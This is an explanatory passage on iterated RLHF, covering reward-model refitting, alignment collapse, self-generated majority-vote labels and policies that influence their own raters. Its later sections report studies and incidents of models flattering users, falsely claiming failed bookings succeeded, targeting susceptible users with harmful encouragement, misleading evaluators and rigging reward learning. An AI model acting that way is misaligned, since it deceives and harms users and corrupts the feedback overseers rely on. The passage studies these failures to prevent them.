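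In reward modelling, D(φ) contains the responses of a policy trained on the reward model φ. Take the earlier example in which raters value a response with x units of detail at 4x − x², so that two units are best. A straight line with an intercept, refitted to the policy's varied responses, led the policy to the best response. Now remove the intercept, so that the reward model is φ·x, and suppose that nearly all of the policy's responses have the same amount of detail, μ. The fit is then

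φ = (4μ − μ²) / μ = 4 − μ

The slope stays positive until μ reaches 4, so a policy that treats φ as fixed keeps adding detail. In the table, the policy starts at μ = 1 and adds half the slope to μ in each round.

| Detail, μ | Refitted slope, φ | True reward | Score of the next policy before refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 4.88 |
| 3.25 | 0.75 | 2.44 | 2.72 |
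| 3.63 | 0.38 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 4 (limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every refit gives the current responses exactly the right score, so a test on those responses would find no error. But scores drop whenever developers refit the reward model, which is a warning sign. For example, the policy at μ = 3.25 scores 4.88 under the old reward model and 2.44 under the new one.

A policy that accounted for the refit would instead maximise φ(μ)·μ, where φ(μ) = 4 − μ. This product equals the true reward, 4μ − μ², so the policy would stop at μ = 2.

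The failure depends on a reward model that is too simple and on responses that vary too little. If the developers added an x² term and kept the ratings from μ = 1 and μ = 2.5, those two points would determine the true curve, and the policy would return to 2. The ratings at 2.5 alone would not be enough, because a line with slope 1.5 also fits them perfectly. Keeping old ratings helps only if the reward model can fit the true curve. If the model is still a line through the origin, the old ratings keep its slope positive for longer, and the policy overshoots even 4.

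More variation changes where the policy stops, but it does not reliably correct the errors of a model that is too simple. In the earlier case without an intercept, the policy stops at about 3.5 when the standard deviation is 1. When the standard deviation is 2, it stops at the right place by coincidence, and when it is larger, the policy stops too early.

The same example shows when retraining fails to converge. Suppose the developers train the policy fully in each round, with a penalty of β·μ²/2 for moving away from zero. The policy then chooses μ = φ/β, and the next slope is 4 − φ/β. With β = 2, successive slopes are 4, 2, 3 and 2.5, approaching 2.67. With β = 0.5, a slope of 3 leads to −2, then 8, then −12. The dividing line is β = 1, below which any change in the slope shifts the data enough to cause a larger change in the next slope.

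Wolf and colleagues connect iterated RLHF to this theory. They note that the condition on the data generally fails, because small changes in a reward model can greatly change the policy that PPO finds. Retraining is then not guaranteed to converge, though it still may. In the example, small policy steps make it converge, but to the wrong response.

Performative optimality is also the wrong goal for a reward model. At μ = 4, the slope, the predicted reward and the true reward are all zero. The prediction error cannot be lower, so this point is performatively optimal as well as stable. A theorem that places stable points near performative optima therefore does not guarantee good responses.

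### Retraining as a game

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this kind of failure as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by choosing its parameters θ. The reward model follows with φ*(θ), the parameters that best fit labels on that policy's responses. If J(θ, φ) is the average score minus the KL penalty, a policy that anticipates the refit maximises

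F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

The chain rule splits its gradient into two terms:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)·(dφ*/dθ)

The first term is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the steering term, which measures how the policy's responses will change its score by changing the next reward model. In the example, the standard term is 4 − μ and the steering term is −μ, so they cancel at μ = 2. Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves out the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses reinforces those errors.

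They also express the steering term as a correction to the reward of each response:

effective reward = r(x, y) + ḡ·I(x, y)

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹·∇ℓ(x, y)

r is the reward model's score, and ḡ is the gradient of the score with respect to φ, averaged over the policy's responses. The influence I measures how φ would shift if response y had slightly more weight in the training data. It depends on ∇ℓ, the gradient of the loss on that response, and on H, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss.

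Suppose the policy in the example is at μ = 2, where the slope is also 2. A response with 3 units of detail scores 6, although its true reward is 3. Giving it more weight would lower the slope, so its effective reward is 1.5. A response with 1 unit scores 2 but has an effective reward of 2.5, and for a response with 2 units, the score and the effective reward are both 4. A policy that maximised the effective reward would therefore stay at μ = 2.

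Foresight helps here because the score after refitting equals the true reward. More generally, if developers fit ratings by ordinary least squares with an intercept, the average score on the policy's responses always equals their average true reward. Fitting comparisons doesn't guarantee this, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. With comparisons, a policy could therefore gain from changes to the reward model that raters would not endorse. Gauthier and colleagues themselves note that a response gets a bonus if training on it makes the reward model overestimate its reward.

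### Testing the correction

Calculating H⁻¹ for a large network is impractical. The paper's method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), therefore adds a simpler correction to the score, multiplied by a constant γ:

correction = −(r − U)·‖∇r‖²

U is the true reward, and ∇r is the gradient of this response's score with respect to φ. The correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. Developers don't know U, so a second version of the correction, called lookahead, uses the change in a response's score between the last two reward models. In the table above, that change would be about −2.44 for the policy at μ = 3.25. For comparisons, both versions of the correction use the error in the predicted preference instead of the error in the score.

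The first tests used artificial responses with a known true reward. In one, each response was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected its true reward, and the reward model was linear with no intercept. Standard training increasingly exploited the 47 irrelevant numbers, while FPO came close to the best response. The paper also gives an exact analysis of a related case, in which the policy gives a single response each round. Retraining then changes the length of the reward model's weight vector but never its direction, and the policy overshoots the best point along that direction.

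These tests support the account of how collapse happens, but they are weaker evidence for FPO because its correction used the true reward. If γ·‖∇r‖² equals 1, the corrected reward is r − (r − U) = U, so the policy trains on the true reward. In the linear test, γ·‖∇r‖² is 1.2 at the best response.

The language-model test ran for 500 rounds. In each round, a policy that began as Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated eight responses to one prompt. Standard training selected the response with the highest score, while FPO added its correction to the scores before selecting. A frozen copy of the original Llama model generated a reference response and also served as the oracle, supplying a preference between the selected response and the reference. The reward model trained on that comparison, and the policy trained to imitate the selected response.

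Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with oracle preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The larger gain may have little to do with foresight. In each round, FPO with oracle preferences used oracle judgements of all eight candidates, while standard training used only the judgement of the selected one. A fairer control would give standard training the same number of oracle judgements. The oracle also rated each response by the probability it assigned to the text, so the extra judgements favoured text typical of the policy's starting model. This could have helped simply by keeping the policy close to that model. The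 evaluation compared the three trained policies only with each other, not with the starting model, so it does not show that standard training made the policy worse.

Lookahead FPO is the fairer test, because it selected responses without using the oracle. Its advantage is small. The reported p-value of 0.029 is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. The estimate seems to work, since it matched the direction of the reward model's true error in about 93% of cases.

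The researchers ran each method only once, and responses during training had at most 32 tokens. They trained only the final layer of the reward model, which made it linear in a fixed set of features and so more like the straight line than a fully retrained network would be. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that their theory assumes a strongly convex loss, which large neural networks do not have. In their small network, the assumption failed at all 81 points where they checked it, although the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one using H⁻¹.

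### Four rounds in AlpacaFarm

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining usually helps. They ran four rounds of RLHF on instructions from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. A fixed gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. They ran most configurations eight times.

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive at high divergences when developers restarted the policy each round, regardless of how they combined the data. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

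Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Sampling from every round while keeping the dataset at its original size was slightly better than using only the latest batch. By the fourth round, the pooled dataset was four times as large as either alternative, so its advantage may come from size as much as from variety. But with the same number of comparisons, the latest batch alone did much better than the first round, which is good evidence that fresh labels help.

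Combining reward models was less effective than pooling data. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models trained so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' weights. With the small reward models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the latest model alone. With the larger ones, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked nearly as well as pooling data by the fourth round.

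Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in every round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy after prolonged training. Starting from a weighted average of the latest policy and its own starting point led to steady improvement, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

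### How both findings can hold

The experiments differ in the conditions that cause failure in the straight-line example. In Wolf and colleagues' best configuration, the reward models had at least 70 million parameters, each round added a thousand comparisons and kept all the old ones, and the policy restarted. In Gauthier and colleagues' language-model test, each round added one comparison, training changed only the reward model's final layer, and the policy never restarted.

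Gauthier and colleagues' own tests with small networks support this explanation. Standard training collapsed when the reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained on only the latest 50 responses. With 256 units per layer, the collapse largely disappeared. With the smaller network, standard training also approached the best response when it kept every past response, although increasing the number of recent responses kept from 1 to 500 did not consistently help. FPO may therefore be unnecessary when developers can train a larger reward model and keep their old labels.

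Wolf and colleagues also found that the policy that continued from one round to the next did not recover, even though the reward model kept receiving new labels. This policy is the closest match to Gauthier and colleagues' set-up. Restarting the policy limits the damage because bad behavior learned in one round can't carry over directly to the next.

A smaller gap between the learned score and the true reward does not rule out collapse. In the straight-line example, the gap disappears at μ = 4, where both are zero. Wolf and colleagues' evidence is stronger because the gold score itself rose. However, four rounds are too few to reveal a slow decline, and their gold model's standards stayed fixed, so repeated exposure to similar answers did not lower its scores.

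### Where the new labels come from

Several recent methods avoid collecting human labels in every round by updating the reward model with labels from other sources. Unlike self-rewarding models, in which the policy judges its own outputs, the three methods below keep a separate reward model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's own progress as the label. R2M (*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*) uses the reward model's existing scores. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses an automatic answer checker.

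| Method | Response labelled as better | Response labelled as worse | Test | Frozen reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual-Taught | The updated policy's | The previous policy's | AlpacaEval 2 | 47.2% | 54.1% |
| R2M | The highest-scoring | The lowest-scoring | AlpacaEval 2 | 28.4% | 34.5% |
| Cooper | One that passes the checker | An altered version that fails it | MATH500 | Below 52% | 58.05% |

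The AlpacaEval figures adjust for response length and come from different experiments, so the rows are not comparable with each other.

Mutual-Taught assumes that training improves the policy. After each policy update, it pairs a new response with an old one and labels the new one as better. This label is often correct early in training, but the method can't detect when further training makes the responses worse. Suppose the policy in the straight-line example moves from μ = 2 to μ = 3. Its true reward falls from 4 to 3, and a rater would prefer the old response. Mutual-Taught would still label the new one as better, so the reward model would keep rewarding extra detail.

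As precautions, Shi and colleagues discard a pair if the current reward model strongly prefers the old response, mix in earlier preference data, and restart the reward model from its original version at each update. They also stop training if the new policy wins fewer than 60% of comparisons with the old one. However, the reward model judges those comparisons, so the checks can miss its existing errors. They acknowledge that unlimited iterations may lead to over-optimisation.

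The results are nevertheless good over the few rounds tested. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 is the judge, the policy's score rose from 23.1% to 54.1%. The comparison with a frozen reward model suggests that updating the reward model contributed about 7 of those 31 points. On Arena-Hard, the policy's score rose from 20.6% to 38.4%. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench increased from 84.7% to 87.0%, almost entirely because of a 9-point gain on reasoning. The updated reward model also helped another policy, a Mistral model, which scored 46.8% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained with it and 42.0% when trained with the original.

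R2M gives the reward model an additional input, the policy's hidden states, which are the numbers the policy computes internally while processing a response. For each prompt, R2M labels the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest-scoring one, then trains the final scoring layer and a small module that reads the hidden states. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores. With Llama 3, the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference labels rose from 72.3% to 78.6% without any new outside labels.

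Such an improvement is possible if the reward model's most confident judgements are usually right and the hidden states contain information it lacked. But if the top response won because of a feature the reward model overrates, such as length or emojis, the new label repeats the mistake.

A control experiment for R2M retrained only the reward model's scoring layer, using the model's own judgements as labels and no hidden states. This raised the AlpacaEval score on chat from 28.4% to 31.0%, but lowered the win rate on summaries from 75.3% to 66.9%. Full R2M, which does use hidden states, reached 81.6% on summaries. A reward model with extra training on genuine preference labels did almost as badly on summaries as the control, at 67.3%, so the drop does not prove that self-generated labels are harmful.

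*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, gives a more pessimistic view of labels from inside the loop. It cites results from the URPO method as evidence that purely self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable evaluator without outside preference data. It also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other may settle on a new form of reward hacking, as they do at μ = 4 in the example.

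Cooper avoids this circularity by using mathematics problems with known answers. In a preliminary test, 96% of the responses its checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of correct responses. Cooper therefore uses the checker to find a correct response for training the reward model, which then scores all of the policy's responses. To produce an incorrect response for training, an assistant model rewrites the correct one to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the answer is wrong.

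With a frozen reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 test collapsed at around step 120 of training, and Cooper prevented this. Its overall benefit was modest, with a reported 0.54% gain in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hong and colleagues argue that continual updates make it harder for the policy to exploit any one weakness. The updates don't target those weaknesses directly, though, because the incorrect examples come from the assistant model. The policy's own wrong answers never enter the reward model's training data, even when they earn high scores.

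## What if the policy changes the source of its labels?

Cooper's automatic checker gives an answer the same verdict no matter how the policy changes. Classical identification similarly depends on the system staying the same when the controller changes. Replacing the thermostat does not change b, the effect of a unit of heating, so an engineer can estimate b under one controller and use it under another. In reward modelling, the judge may change with the policy. In some training methods the policy labels its own responses, and in others the judges are people who talk to the policy and whose views may change as a result.

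Suppose users value a unit of flattery at 0.2 points when they rarely receive any, and at 0.7 points once they are used to a flattering chatbot. A reward model fitted to early labels estimates 0.2, and one fitted to later labels estimates 0.7. Each is correct for the period its labels came from. Pooling the two batches equally gives 0.45, which is wrong for both periods. More labels, more varied responses or a more flexible model would not settle which value to use, because none of the labels is mistaken. Performative prediction describes how retraining behaves when deploying a model changes the data used to train the next one, but developers still have to decide which value they want.

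### When the majority is wrong

A policy can label its own responses by majority vote, without a person or an answer key. It answers the same question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training reinforces the responses that match it.

Suppose the policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%. Adding votes makes the label worse:

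| Responses in the vote | Chance that the wrong answer wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 15 | 79% |
| 101 | 98% |

The votes are sampled from the policy, so collecting more of them identifies the policy's most likely answer more reliably. Training then makes that answer even more likely. If the wrong answer always wins, and each round trains the policy fully with a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the previous round's policy, the odds of the wrong answer grow by a factor of e each round. The correct answer's share falls from 40% to 20%, 8% and then 3%. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) states the general result that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the policy's most likely answer to 1.

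Training a policy towards its own most common answers often raises accuracy at first. Suppose a policy answers 70 of 100 questions correctly 60% of the time. It answers the other 30 correctly 40% of the time, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer to each. Its average accuracy is 54%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 70%, but the policy now gets those 30 questions wrong every time.

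Sharpening favourite answers may not fully explain these gains, because a network uses the same parameters for every question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the update from majority-vote labels with the update from true labels. Wrong labels can shorten the step in the right direction or add a push in another direction. If these pushes are unrelated across questions, they cancel in a large batch, much as fresh label noise averages out. In five models, the errors were as unrelated as those from random rewards, and the two updates pointed in the same direction within measurement error. The result applies to single updates, and a full run with true labels still ended ahead of one with majority-vote labels.

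Majority voting does not cancel errors that most of the answers share. In an experiment from *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on majority votes learned to answer "1" to almost every question, although "1" was correct only about 2.4% of the time. Its training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The paper's remedy is to block the training signal on the tokens of the final answer, so that the reward can't directly reinforce a particular answer.

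Training can also fail when almost every label is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a run on AIME25, a set of hard competition problems. The policy's responses to each question became more alike until nearly all of them matched, and its accuracy fell to zero. This failure is most likely on hard questions, since *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong rises sharply with difficulty.

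Weak majorities cause an additional problem under GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of responses. If a fraction f of the responses match the label, each of them gets a rescaled reward of √((1 − f)/f). That is 0.8 when 60% match and 3 when only 10% do, so GRPO reinforces each matching response most strongly when the label is least reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore reinforces an answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. This helps when the votes are scattered, but it would still reinforce a wrong answer that the policy strongly favours. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, raises the same concern about several such safeguards, because the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

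### Measuring how far a policy confirms itself

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separate three properties of a self-generated reward. Let r be the reward a response receives, r* the reward it would receive from an answer key, and r̃ the reward the policy would assign by polling only its own responses. Then

noise = average of |r − r*|

coupling = 1 − average of |r − r̃|

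skew = (under-reward / over-reward) − (share of right responses / share of wrong responses)

Under-reward is the average amount by which rewards fall short of r*, and over-reward is the average amount by which they exceed it. If errors were equally common on right and wrong responses, the skew would be zero. A negative skew means wrong responses receive too much reward more often than random errors would explain.

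In the 40/60 example, a majority vote gives every response the opposite of the correct reward, so the noise is 1. A softer rule sets each response's reward to the share of votes its answer received. Wrong responses then get 0.6 and right ones 0.4, so the noise falls to 0.6, but the wrong answer still gets the higher reward. Coupling is 1 under both rules. The skew is zero on this question because the error is the same size for every response. When the 100 questions above are pooled, the errors all occur on the 30 questions where most responses are wrong, and the skew is about −0.5.

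Tan and colleagues tested each property separately by corrupting true rewards on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems. More noise slowed training and lowered final accuracy, and enough noise made training collapse. At a fixed amount of noise, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward right ones. Coupling reinforced the answers the policy already tended to give, which helped when the majority answer was right and did harm when it was wrong.

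Their remedy, RLER, trains two policies on different questions and pools their responses for the vote. Each response's reward combines an all-or-nothing score for matching the majority answer with the share of votes its answer received. The all-or-nothing score counts for more when the two policies are more confident. RLER also trains on fewer of the responses that match a doubtful majority. At the end, it merges the two policies.

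The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on six mathematics tests. The first column of figures shows average accuracy over eight attempts, and the second shows the share of problems with at least one correct attempt.

| Training | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model judges its own responses | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
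| Share of votes | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| RLER | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

RLER comes within 1.4 points of training on true answers. But every self-rewarding method lowered the share of problems solved at least once, while training on true answers did not. The self-rewarded policies became more consistent but lost some correct answers they had previously found by chance, as the 40/60 example predicts for questions where the majority is wrong.

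A second policy helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it answers the example question correctly 70% of the time, the pooled share of correct answers is 55%, and the majority vote is correct. Both policies in the main experiment were versions of the same Qwen model, so they probably shared many errors. When their joint majority was wrong, RLER's selection of responses reduced the noise from 65.5% to 50.5%, which is still high.

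### Anchors outside the loop

Labels that do not come from the policy can correct a wrong majority if they have enough weight. Suppose a fraction w of the reward comes from an answer key and the rest from the majority vote. In the 40/60 example, a correct response receives w and a wrong one receives 1 − w, so training favours the correct answer only if w is above one half.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds outside information to the vote by checking responses with a tool and giving verified ones more weight. If verification doubled the weight of every correct response in the example and of no wrong ones, the correct answer would win by 80 to 60. This works only for questions that a tool can check.

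Open-ended tasks have no fixed answers to check a critic against, so the critic has to be corrected using other tasks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, refined the critic for its 2025 model Kimi K2 on tasks with checkable answers. Because those answers are fixed, the critic can't simply drift with the policy on those tasks. The method assumes that learning to judge mathematics or code accurately also makes the critic better at judging essays. The policy could still learn to exploit flaws in the critic's judgment that no checkable task reveals.

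*Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) ties the reward for open-ended tasks more directly to an outside standard. The policy writes a rubric (a list of criteria for a good answer) and then writes the answer. Part of the reward depends on whether the answer meets the policy's own rubric, and part on whether it meets a "golden" rubric from an existing dataset. The golden rubric prevents the policy from earning full reward by writing trivial criteria, because the policy benefits from its own rubric only when meeting it also tends to satisfy the golden one.

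*Reward Engine* (2026) has a language model construct the reward and then tests it against counterexamples before use. It accepts a repair only if the repaired reward still handles the earlier cases, and it freezes the reward while the agent uses it. Freezing stops the agent from changing the reward during use, but the agent may still exploit errors that the counterexamples missed. Developers can add such errors to the accumulated cases before the next version.

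### When users supply the labels

A chatbot can influence its users, even though they are outside the network. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

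OpenAI had tested the new model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but the company's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the model. The user test was not an independent check on the thumbs data, because it relied partly on the same ratings. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a flattering model does well both in training and in the test.

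The episode is good evidence that user approval can favour bad responses in a real product. It doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that the model changed what users valued, since they may have liked flattery all along.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated ratings to see how far this could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and repeatedly updated it on conversations that simulated users had rated highly or poorly. The model learned different harmful behaviours in four settings:

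| Setting | What the trained model did |
|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Encouraged drug use, theft or violence when the user wanted to hear it |
| Booking a ticket | Claimed that a failed booking had succeeded |
| Advice on a risky action | Left out the harmful consequences |
| Political questions | Agreed strongly with the user's views, however extreme |

In a follow-up experiment in the therapy setting, only 2% of the users were responsive to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from the background information in the conversation and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice.

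Averages can hide this almost completely. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to harmful encouragement. Responsible advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 20% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. Giving everyone responsible advice would earn 79.0% approval. Switching everyone to harmful encouragement would lower that to 21.4%, but switching only the susceptible users would raise it to 80.2%, so a developer comparing that version with the original would see a small improvement. Williams and colleagues similarly found that their most harmful models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

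Targeting has the same structure as the earlier example in which generous users happened to receive longer answers, except that the reward now creates the link between user and response. A reward model with information about which users were susceptible would predict their ratings more accurately, and a policy trained on it would target them better. Adjusting for user traits corrects the estimate of what each user will approve of, but approval is the wrong goal in this case.

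Two common safeguards helped only partly. Adding general safety data improved scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from training often helped more. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model still had an incentive to avoid admitting an error. It learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

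Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users in these experiments to reward harmful behaviour, and describe the setting with risky advice as unrealistic. The results show that ordinary training can find a harmful strategy even if the users who reward it are rare, but they don't measure how many real users would reward it.

### Convincing a rater without being right

Paid raters offer some protection, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its response. But it can still learn to write responses that mislead most readers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model argued for one of two answers to a question about a long passage, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether that answer was right. In another, evaluators had ten minutes to judge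 a computer program.

The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. In the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed its two simplest tests.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after RLHF | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
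| Evaluators' error rate before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. The models had learned to invent or select evidence for wrong answers and to write programs whose mistakes were harder to find.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how much of this would happen in a well-built system. They examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage, and that the policy received too little of it to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. Neither the reward models nor the policy could learn which answers were true, so persuasive style was the main thing training could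 reward.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training and no longer fell as the reward model's score rose. When they kept the newer model but again withheld the passage from the reward model and cut it short for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance but still did not fall as the score rose. The change of model or prompting may therefore also have mattered. They did not repeat the human study or the programming task, where shortened prompts affected roughly a third of the problems.

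The original result is best read as a warning about raters and reward models that lack the information to check an answer. It does not require the raters to change, since an evaluator who accepts a fabricated quotation today might have accepted it before RLHF. In identification terms, the plant is fixed and the reward model may estimate it accurately, but its output reflects how convincing a response is, while developers wanted to know whether the response was true.

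### How much do chatbots change their judges?

To show that a policy changes the people whose judgements it learns from, an experiment has to compare people's judgements with and without exposure to the policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, made this comparison for opinions about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and randomly assigned some of them a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

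After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved support for a monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale did detect a small covert effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

The chatbot had few chances to persuade, because it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the covert group never encountered the subject at all. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A brief remark in a conversation about something else is probably much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

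This is reassuring about one way a policy could influence its labels, in which a chatbot slowly changes people's views and they then reward it for agreeing with the new ones. The experiment also suggests that user ratings would discourage a chatbot from trying this. Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues also used a reward model to score replies to 437 messages. Replies written under the covert instructions scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones, so training a policy on those scores would discourage open argument.

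But a policy that learns from ratings can try to influence the user's opinion of its answer in every conversation, even when politics doesn't come up. Agreeing with the user is often the easiest way to do this. In the experiment, the chatbot had to disagree with the user. It also followed a fixed prompt, so it never learned from feedback which arguments worked. The result is therefore weak evidence about the flattery in GPT-4o or the targeted encouragement in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

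Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were, by contrast, reliably better at open persuasion than professional canvassers and champion debaters. Persuading people towards a false belief does not necessarily lower a chatbot's ratings. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Participants whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose model argued against it.

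That comparison matters for reward modelling because such ratings could serve as labels. A policy trained on them would learn to promote the theory rather than debunk it. The experiment doesn't compare promotion with a neutral conversation, so it doesn't show whether a policy would raise the subject to get higher ratings. Overall, the evidence that people reward some misleading responses is much stronger than the evidence that chatbots gradually change what people value.

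### Learning processes that a policy can rig

Armstrong and colleagues worked out in general when an agent can influence the reward it is learning. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and then adopts the answer as a goal. A child who sets out to be a banker can expect a reward of 10, and one who sets out to be a doctor can expect 1. The child's choice of parent can have three kinds of effect:

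| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Term |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, though the child does not know what | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal chances, independently of each other | Can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker and the father says doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent's actions cannot change the fact being learned. It is unriggable, a weaker condition, if no policy can change the expected reward function. The expectation is then a martingale, so it may move as answers arrive, but the agent cannot choose the direction.

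An agent that can rig the process may choose an action that is worse for every goal it could end up with. If asking the mother loses one point under either career, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 points is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the mother is worse than asking the father under the banker reward function and under the doctor one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce such a choice once the reward functions are suitably relabelled.

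An agent can still exploit a process that meets the weaker condition. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that it earns the reward when its opponent wins. The chance that the final goal is "White wins" remains one half, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

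An agent can also score higher by its own measure if it refuses to learn. In a simulation on a small grid, both parents would have told the agent to become a doctor. The agent avoided them and went straight for the banker's money, because it counted half of the banker's reward as long as neither parent had answered. It earned 4.9 points by its own measure but −0.1 under the correct goal. An agent that used the answer it would have received earned 0.9.

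Majority voting is riggable because the policy's own responses determine which answer counts as correct, whereas an answer key is uninfluenceable. Human ratings fall between the two, depending on whether the policy affects the rater and whether training gives it credit for doing so. Ordinary iterated RLHF usually gives no credit for changing the next reward model, since it leaves out the steering term in Gauthier and colleagues' analysis. But if a user rates a conversation after the policy has influenced them, ordinary training rewards that influence without requiring foresight.

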